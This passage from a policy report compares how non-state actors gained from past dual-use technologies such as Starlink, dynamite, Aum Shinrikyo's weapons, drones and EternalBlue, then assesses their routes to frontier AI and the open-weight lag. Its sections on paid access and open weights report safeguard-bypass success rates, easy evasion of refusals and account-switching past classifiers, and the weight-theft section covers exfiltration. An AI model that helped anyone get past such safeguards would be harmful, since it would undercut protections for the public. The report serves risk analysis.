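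SpaceX can switch this service on or off by area, block individual terminals, and cut the connection when a terminal moves faster than a set speed. Its terms of service also restrict what customers may do with the network.

Musk and SpaceX have acknowledged several decisions to limit the service. In September 2022, Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said a year later that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). His biographer Walter Isaacson had written that Musk ordered existing coverage near Crimea to be shut off, but conceded that this account was flawed after Musk said there had never been any coverage there. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. If so, the law already restricted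 his choice, though he made clear that he didn't want to help with the attack anyway. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive purposes.

The best-documented use of this power hurt Russia. TechSpot reports that Russian troops had come to depend on thousands of Starlink terminals smuggled through Central Asia and had begun fitting them to drones. In early February 2026 SpaceX blocked unverified terminals from connecting in Ukraine, and Musk confirmed publicly that the block had worked. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that it was already making Ukrainian supply lines harder for Russia to hit. The block weakened the Russian army but did not stop it. OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank, lists it among the causes of worse Russian communications but also describes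 Russian advances in several places that month.

Other episodes are disputed. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was counterattacking. They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. The sources believed Musk feared nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written earlier in 2025 that "We would never do such a thing". Two Ukrainians who were in the region described outages, one lasting several hours and one several days, so the service clearly failed in some way, but the claim that Musk ordered it rests on anonymous sources. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson.

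The most recent dispute is over Starshield, SpaceX's version of the network for governments and armed forces. Ukraine gets it through an agreement with the US government and uses it for reconnaissance drones and for intercepting Russian attack drones (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drone crews' connections failed above a low speed. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who traced the order to the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that Musk decided on the restrictions. Musk said that the US military and the president set Starshield's limits, while President Trump and his defence secretary denied ordering the change, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is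 “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits* (2026). The two anonymous accounts could both be right if an official asked for the restrictions and Musk agreed.

Ukraine said the service was back to normal after more than a week, but in November it reported a new limit of 100 miles per hour. A SpaceX official said this was false and nothing had changed, according to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026). The article also quotes Rob Lee, an American military analyst, who had heard about the limit from a Ukrainian unit but thought it too early to judge its effect on the fighting. Two US senators, one from each party, called the reported restrictions outrageous.

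Ukraine could not reverse the October order, whoever gave it. SpaceX is subject to American law, so the US government has leverage over it that Ukraine, Poland and the EU lack. It matters less to them whether Musk or the White House made the decision, since either could cut off a service they need. The US government has used similar leverage over satellite imagery. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying through a government portal, and Maxar, which took the images, went along with this.

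### Contracts and rival systems

Governments first responded by paying for the service. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. Poland bought about half of Ukraine's terminals and pays for their subscriptions. A contract gives the paying government some say over the service, though the 2026 disputes suggest it doesn't settle who can change the limits.

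The US government also depends on SpaceX, which holds about $22 billion in government contracts, according to Reuters. When Trump and Musk fell out in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk soon withdrew his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already asked whether it amounted to notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. SpaceX could seriously damage the US space programme, but it would lose one of its largest customers by doing so.

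Other governments want a second supplier. The European firm OneWeb had about 650 satellites in 2025, while SpaceX had more than 7,900. Amazon and several Chinese ventures are building networks, Taiwan is developing its own, and the European Union is working to pool its members' satellite capacity for government use. Ukraine is also working on a system, but its officials admit that it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that a country at peace wants the best product at the best price, but that in wartime it wants duplicate systems. For now, there are few alternatives to Starlink. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said in November 2026 that Ukraine and other European countries could not protect their citizens without access to these satellites.

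Private companies can now own space technology, but they remain under state jurisdiction. AI developers are largely in the same position. The first private actors to gain from space technology were companies that took government money and needed government licenses to launch.

### What armed groups have gained

Armed groups have benefited mainly as customers. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 navigated by GPS and spoke to their handlers in Pakistan by satellite phone. The United States operates GPS but can't deny it to one particular receiver, because the satellites broadcast an open signal. Satellite images are easier to withhold, because someone has to sell them. In 2025 the US State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang, of supporting Houthi attacks on American interests with satellite images, which the company denied. AFP reported in 2023 that the Russian mercenary group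 Wagner had signed a contract in 2022 to buy two Chinese observation satellites already in orbit. Wagner was fighting for the Russian state at the time, so it is a doubtful example of an independent group.

Users of a network like Starlink can communicate only as long as the operator allows. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The criminals could presumably smuggle in more, as the Russian army did, but the company could cut those off too once it identified them.

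The most destructive space-related technology that armed groups have is the ballistic missile, which they got from states. Iran has supplied missiles and parts to the Houthis in Yemen, who have fired them at Israel from more than 1,600 kilometres away. A missile with that range climbs above the atmosphere but is far from able to reach orbit. It needs a speed of about 4 kilometres per second, while a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8. Reaching orbital speed takes nearly four times the energy per kilogram, and the fuel required grows even faster because the rocket has to lift its own fuel.

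No armed group has put a satellite into orbit. A launch site is large and easy to see from above, and most new rockets fail at first, so a group would have to protect the site through several attempts. SpaceX reached orbit on its fourth attempt, from a site the US Army let it use. A group also has little reason to try if it can buy satellite images and rent a satellite connection.

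## What happened when other dual-use technologies spread?

No armed group has obtained a nuclear weapon, and space technology has reached such groups mostly as a service that others can cut off. But terrorists, rebels and criminals have obtained several other dual-use technologies that they could then use as they liked. Two theories, both from before ChatGPT, are meant to predict which technologies will spread in this way and who will gain from them.

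### Two theories

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The cost is mostly the price of each unit of hardware, and it is lower if the technology also has civilian buyers. Horowitz expects an organisation to change more easily if it is young, defines its task broadly and spends freely on experiments. According to a book review in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, expensive innovations tend to reinforce the states that already lead, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first adopter a longer lead.

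In this scheme, nuclear weapons are expensive but fairly easy for an army to absorb. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, another review of the book, adds that Horowitz expected their cost to fall as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to recruit and train people differently. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* describes how al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the mid-1990s but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had established methods, did not adopt the tactic.

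Gilli and Gilli re-examined the suicide bombing case in *The spread of military innovations*. After correcting what they saw as problems in the research design, they found that the case did not support Horowitz's theory. They put more weight on incentives, because suicide bombing helps a group overcome an enemy with better technology. The Yale Review of International Studies criticises Horowitz for defining organisational capacity so loosely that an analyst might credit an army with the capacity to adopt a weapon simply because it did adopt it.

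In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Scientific and military elites could restrict closed technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar, she explains in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, because they required a lot of capital, were hard to develop and were classified. In an open revolution, people can buy the new technology in shops and adapt it at home. She thinks we are in an open revolution now, and that the last one came at the end of the nineteenth century.

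*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) lists the traits that Cronin says non-state groups look for in a weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective, and preferably work in many settings and combine well with other new technologies. Cronin found that insurgents have rarely used the most advanced technology of their time and have mostly found unexpected uses for things that were already common.

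Both theories predict that small groups will struggle to get nuclear weapons but will readily adopt cheap, simple weapons. They differ over tools that are easy to get but hard to use well. Cronin treats simplicity as a property of the tool, while Horowitz thinks the difficulty also depends on the organisation using it. On his view, a tool that suits one group may be useless to another.

### Dynamite

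Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it to miners and railway builders. Hammes cites the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya's killing of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 as an early example of its use in terrorism. Anarchists and others then carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that supply mattered, but factories and large cities both tend to be in industrial regions, which probably explains some of the pattern.

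Cronin credits regulation with reducing the number of bombings in Europe. The United States did little to regulate dynamite, and anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. In her account, the bombings continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them.

Dynamite let a handful of people kill a head of state, but no anarchist group took power as a result. Alexander II's son succeeded him, hanged several of the conspirators and reversed some of his father's reforms. The 1920 Wall Street bombing killed at least 30 people and wounded hundreds, but American finance carried on. Dynamite was so cheap and easy to use that both theories correctly predict its spread, so the case hardly helps us choose between them.

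### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and scientific talent than most terrorist groups. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and even more in Russia. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a Japanese government estimate that the cult had assets of about $1 billion. Aum organised itself like a government, and its ministry of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members, some of them skilled scientists. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) estimates that Aum spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons of mass destruction.

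Aum began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, after Asahara and his followers lost badly in a parliamentary election. Over the next few years it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and reports that a member who fell into a tank of supposed toxin showed no symptoms.

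The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 660. On 20 March 1995 it attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) reports that 13 people died and 6,226 reported injuries to the police. Most victims had mild symptoms at first, but many survey respondents still had eye trouble and signs of trauma more than ten years later. A month after the Tokyo attack, an ordinary truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people.

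Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). The head of the biological programme had studied virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. Olson (1999) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo* that most of the cult's scientists and engineers were young and inexperienced, and that it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

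The cult also managed its programmes badly. It dropped and restarted projects, partly on Asahara's whims, and tested its products poorly. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere harms scientific judgement, so cults may be especially unsuited to this work. Asahara himself concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

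Police pressure explains little of Aum's failure. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell and slime falling from an Aum building, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Aum therefore had several years to learn from its mistakes. But police raided its sites within 48 hours of the subway attack and arrested more than 200 key members in the following weeks. Japan executed Aum's leader, Asahara, in 2018.

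By Horowitz's measures, Aum would seem well placed to adopt a new weapon, since it was young, rich and eager to experiment. That helps explain why it tried so many weapons, but not why most of them failed. His work on armed groups explains the failures better because it includes the tacit knowledge that groups get from one another, and Aum had no equivalent of Hezbollah to teach it. Cronin's theory also fits, since biological weapons are neither simple nor cheap to make.

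### Armed drones

Small drones match Cronin's list much more closely. Kreps cites a count of 440 cases in which non-state actors attacked with armed drones. Ninety-nine per cent took place between August 2016 and March 2020, and all but seven were in the Middle East and North Africa. Drones sold in ordinary shops thus became a common weapon within a few years, but mainly in one region, where several groups were already fighting wars.

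Islamic State built its drone programme without a state sponsor. According to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, it used drones to drop explosives, to observe during artillery or car-bomb attacks, and to film propaganda. In 2017 it flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and nearly stopped Iraqi forces from moving, as they had little but small arms to fire back with. Iraqi troops still recaptured Mosul that July, and the group lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019.

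Islamic State's engineers also improved their car bombs by trial and error for years. Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul because so many of the engineers were dead. The group still had cars and explosives, but it had lost much of the skill needed to turn them into effective weapons.

The Houthis in Yemen have achieved more with drones than Islamic State did, but they had much more help. Iran has supplied them with designs and parts. They took the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, before drones were an important part of their arsenal. In July 2024 one of their drones flew more than 2,000 kilometres and killed a man in Tel Aviv. From November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles, drones and explosive boats, and by the end of July 2025 they had sunk four. Many shipping companies sent their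 vessels around Africa instead, and Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024.

Cheap drones account for only part of this. Missiles did much of the damage at sea, and the Houthis govern millions of people next to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Their case resembles that of the AK-47 rifle, Cronin's other main historical example, which reached insurgents everywhere because governments in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China had built factories for it. States have also adopted small drones on a far larger scale than any armed group, and Ukraine alone now makes millions a year. Cronin's theory correctly predicts that armed groups will adopt such a tool, but they will not necessarily gain more from it than states do.

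### EternalBlue and encryption

EternalBlue was code that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software built into Microsoft Windows. Drones have to be manufactured, but anyone who had EternalBlue could copy it for free. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members have not been publicly identified, published the code.

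WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It posed as ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their data, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Both countries deny responsibility.

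Criminals also used EternalBlue, but mostly for less conspicuous attacks. According to the security firm Proofpoint, one gang used it to infect more than half a million computers and mine cryptocurrency on them, earning a few million dollars by early 2018.

So a weapon that anybody could copy did its greatest damage when states used it. Organisation explains some of this. The attackers behind NotPetya broke into a Ukrainian software company and spread their attack through updates to its popular accounting program, which took access and planning that the leaked code did not provide. But WannaCry was fairly crude, and a competent criminal gang could probably have written it. A British researcher slowed it dramatically by registering a web address he found in its code, and it collected only about $140,000 in ransom in the first few months. Gangs may have had little reason to cause worldwide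 disruption for so little money, which supports Gilli and Gilli's emphasis on incentives.

Strong encryption shows how hard it is to stop software at a border. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal investigators closed a three-year investigation in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

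US export controls made it easier for American companies to sell weak encryption abroad than strong encryption. A common export version used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The American version used a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on computers at the institutions where he worked. Foreign customers could tell that the export version was weaker, and foreign firms could write their own software. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

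The controls probably delayed strong encryption in some everyday products, but they could not keep it from a determined group. Banks, online shops and ordinary users gained most from its spread. Criminals also gained, and ransomware depends on it. Police adapted by hacking devices or services instead of trying to break the encryption itself. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, which led to more than 6,500 arrests by mid-2023.

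### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares these cases with frontier AI. Using a model and building one have separate rows because they differ so much in cost.

| Technology | Physical choke point | Cost of copying | Tacit knowledge needed | Time to spread | Who gained most | Did a non-state actor gain more than local advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Weak (factories) | Low | Little | 14 years from patent to the tsar's death | Mining and construction | No |
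| Chemical weapons | Some controlled chemicals | High | Moderate | 56 years from the discovery of sarin to the Matsumoto attack | States | No |
| Biological weapons | Dangerous strains | High | A great deal | Aum never succeeded | Nobody clearly | No |
| Armed drones | Weak for small drones, stronger for long-range ones | Low to moderate | Some | About 15 years from American use to Islamic State's | States | The Houthis came closest, with Iranian help |
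| EternalBlue | None | Almost nothing | Little to run it, more to plan a large attack | 4 weeks from leak to WannaCry | States did most damage, criminals made some money | No |
| Strong encryption | None | Almost nothing | Little | Soon after PGP's release | Businesses and ordinary users | No |
| Frontier AI: using a model | Inference compute, for heavy use | Very low for open weights | Depends on the task | At once for customers, after the lag for open weights | Unclear | No known case among outside actors |
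| Frontier AI: building a model | Advanced chips | Very high without the weights | A great deal | Still few developers | AI developers | Still open |

Horowitz applied his own theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which make many other things possible, and he expected training to need expensive hardware. A trained model, however, is software and can spread like other software. If most countries continued to be unable to obtain the hardware, he thought, AI would spread mainly through trade, government agreements and spying, which would favour the leaders.

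Horowitz was writing about AI systems designed for single tasks, but the division still applies to frontier models. Building one is expensive, so on his theory it should help those who are already rich. Using one is cheap, which should threaten the leaders if smaller groups can reorganise around it faster than the leaders can. A young militia might do that sooner than an old army. But access alone does little to determine who gains an advantage. Horowitz gives the example of nineteenth-century Europe, where every country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them in war.

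An open-weight model has most of the traits on Cronin's list. It is accessible, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide, although running a large one takes costly hardware. But it only produces text, code or images, so it needs a computer network, a machine or a person to do damage. Cronin found that insurgents adapt common tools, which suggests that armed groups will mostly use models that are no longer at the frontier. Boko Haram's reported use of AI may be an example. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the worst cases more severe, but to make likelier ones, such as propaganda and attack planning, only moderately more severe.

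Expertise is the most important part of the comparison and the least certain. People could not learn chemistry from dynamite or get advice on choosing a target from EternalBlue, but an AI model can explain a method, answer questions about it and suggest why an attempt failed. Models provide the kind of information found in a manual, and they may also provide some tacit knowledge. Aum had few experienced specialists who could have told its leaders that their biological material was harmless, and a capable model without effective safeguards might have provided some of that missing expertise.

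An AI model would not have given Aum a dangerous strain, hands-on skill or a more sensible leader. Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed for other reasons even if the cult had overcome its first obstacle. But a model might help with several obstacles at once, and the gains would then multiply, as the odds do in Mueller's calculation about nuclear plots. In a hypothetical example, a group with a 20 per cent chance at each of five steps would complete them all about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). If AI doubled the chance at every step, the group would succeed about once in 100 attempts (0.4⁵), or 32 times as often, whereas doubling the chance at only one step would just double the overall chance. Nobody knows how many of Aum's obstacles a model could have lowered.

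The comparison is even harder because AI changes faster. Dynamite changed little between 1880 and 1900, so police and lawmakers had decades to learn how to deal with it, while developers release better AI models every few months.

How a group gets the model also matters. A closed model is more like a Starlink terminal, since the provider can cut off access, while published weights are more like the leaked EternalBlue code, since nobody can recall the copies. Microsoft could at least protect Windows users from EternalBlue by repairing the one flaw it exploited, but no single repair could protect people from everything that someone might do with a general-purpose model.

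## How can people outside governments get frontier AI, and how soon?

An outside actor can pay to use a closed model, download an open-weight one, train its own model on another model's answers, steal a developer's weights, or train a model from scratch. Paying is quick and cheap, but the developer keeps control of the model. A downloaded model is outside the developer's control, but it will usually be some months behind the best closed ones. The remaining routes take money, skill or inside help that few outside actors have.

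### Paying for a closed model

Anyone with a bank card can use most closed models, either by subscribing or by paying per token (a piece of text a little shorter than the average word). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one such test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 for 100 million tokens, which is as much text as several hundred novels.

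The main obstacle is the developer, which often uses separate programs called classifiers to scan conversations for misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of some simple ways of getting past safeguards. None worked against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, but they worked 64 to 100 per cent of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were partly testing their employer's product.

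Anthropic is less confident about its future models. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Classifiers also have trouble with dual-use requests, since a criminal and a security engineer may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. Someone who loses an account can also try to open another under a different name.

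Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 an export restriction effectively banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026). Anthropic has since put later versions on sale.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Open weights cost nothing to download, but running a large model requires expensive hardware. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte of memory, roughly thirty times what the largest home graphics cards hold. Smaller models are less capable, but the research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

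Most users of large open-weight models rent computers or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. AISI estimated that the 100 million tokens that cost $85 with Claude would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because a low price doesn't help if the model fails, AISI also compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the model makers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

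A hosting company could also refuse a customer, but the customer can move to another host or rent servers and run the model on them directly. Misuse would be hard to spot in a host's traffic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. An attack that used 100 million tokens would be less than one part in 400,000 of Fireworks' daily traffic.

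Once a model's weights are public, the developer has little control over it beyond the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence banned military use, for example, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Refusals were also rare when AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, and AISI easily got around the few it met.

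A government therefore has to act before a model's weights are published, and so far none has done much. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones. An American rule would also do little to constrain the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights.

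### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train a small Meta model on 52,000 examples produced by an OpenAI model. They called the result Alpaca. Researchers at Berkeley later found that models made this way imitated the stronger model's style much better than its factual accuracy.

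Distillation on a larger scale can transfer more of a model's skill. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for a typical account to have looked like an ordinary busy customer's. Developers can ban distillation in their terms of service, look for accounts that behave alike, and show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures don't completely stop a patient competitor, because any useful answer can be used to train another model.

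An armed group has little reason to distil a frontier model itself. It would need a good model to start from, people who know how to train it, and a lot of computing power, and the result would probably still be worse than the frontier model. Distillation matters to such groups mainly because it can help companies that publish open weights catch up sooner.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a developer's weights gets the current model without the developer's monitoring, and perhaps an unreleased model too. The best-known leaks so far began with people who had permission to use the weights. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models. Stealing weights through the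 public interface is much harder. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, but they could not get the rest.

Developers can limit how many people can access the weights and how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Copying one terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take a thief a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but about three months at a million bits per second, which gives the developer much more time to notice. An insider who can carry out a disk avoids this limit, so developers also have to vet their staff and control who enters their buildings.

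State intelligence services are the most likely to steal a frontier model, because they can recruit insiders and spend years on a single target. A skilled criminal gang might also succeed, but it would then need enough hardware to run the model, or a buyer who had it. Theft is the only route that could give an outside actor a frontier model without delay or supervision, so even a small chance of it matters.

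### Training a model from scratch

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that when he and his colleagues began studying these trends, a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, about what an academic grant could cover. They predicted that models would keep improving as the cost rose to $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, levels he said the industry was now reaching.

It costs much less to reach a level that others have already reached. Researchers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 appeared six and a half months later and scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly one eighty-sixth as many. A rough conversion into money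 assumes that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour:

Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4 million chip-hours, or about $8 million

Grok 4: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours, or about $700 million

These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run. Still, $8 million is less than Aum Shinrikyo spent on its weapons programmes. A rich group could afford to train a model several months out of date, but it would struggle to recruit engineers with the necessary experience and to rent thousands of chips for weeks without attracting attention. It also has little reason to try, since Moonshot gives its model away.

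The supply of chips limits who can train frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A few companies and governments can assemble enough computing power to compete for the lead.

### How long is the lag?

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the latest date on which the best closed model was no better, and count the time since then. AISI has done this for hacking tasks, and did it again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI has done it with its general index and with a cybersecurity index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate.

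| Estimate | Tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
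| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index from another group | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | First to reach each score | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 months (private) |

Epoch AI's general index combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then averaged the time between the two lines. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model.

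For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year so far and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still behind can pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

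The gap in index points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI found elsewhere that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress (8/14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). The increase from three months to four between the two estimates is well within the uncertainty of the first.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

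The simulated networks are a harder test because a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

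AISI warned in July that its figures could not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models had largely done so by the end of the year. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new and better-protected networks. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while freely available models had become more capable.

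### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It was 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release, when it drops. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four-month average could therefore both be right even if nothing had changed between May and November.

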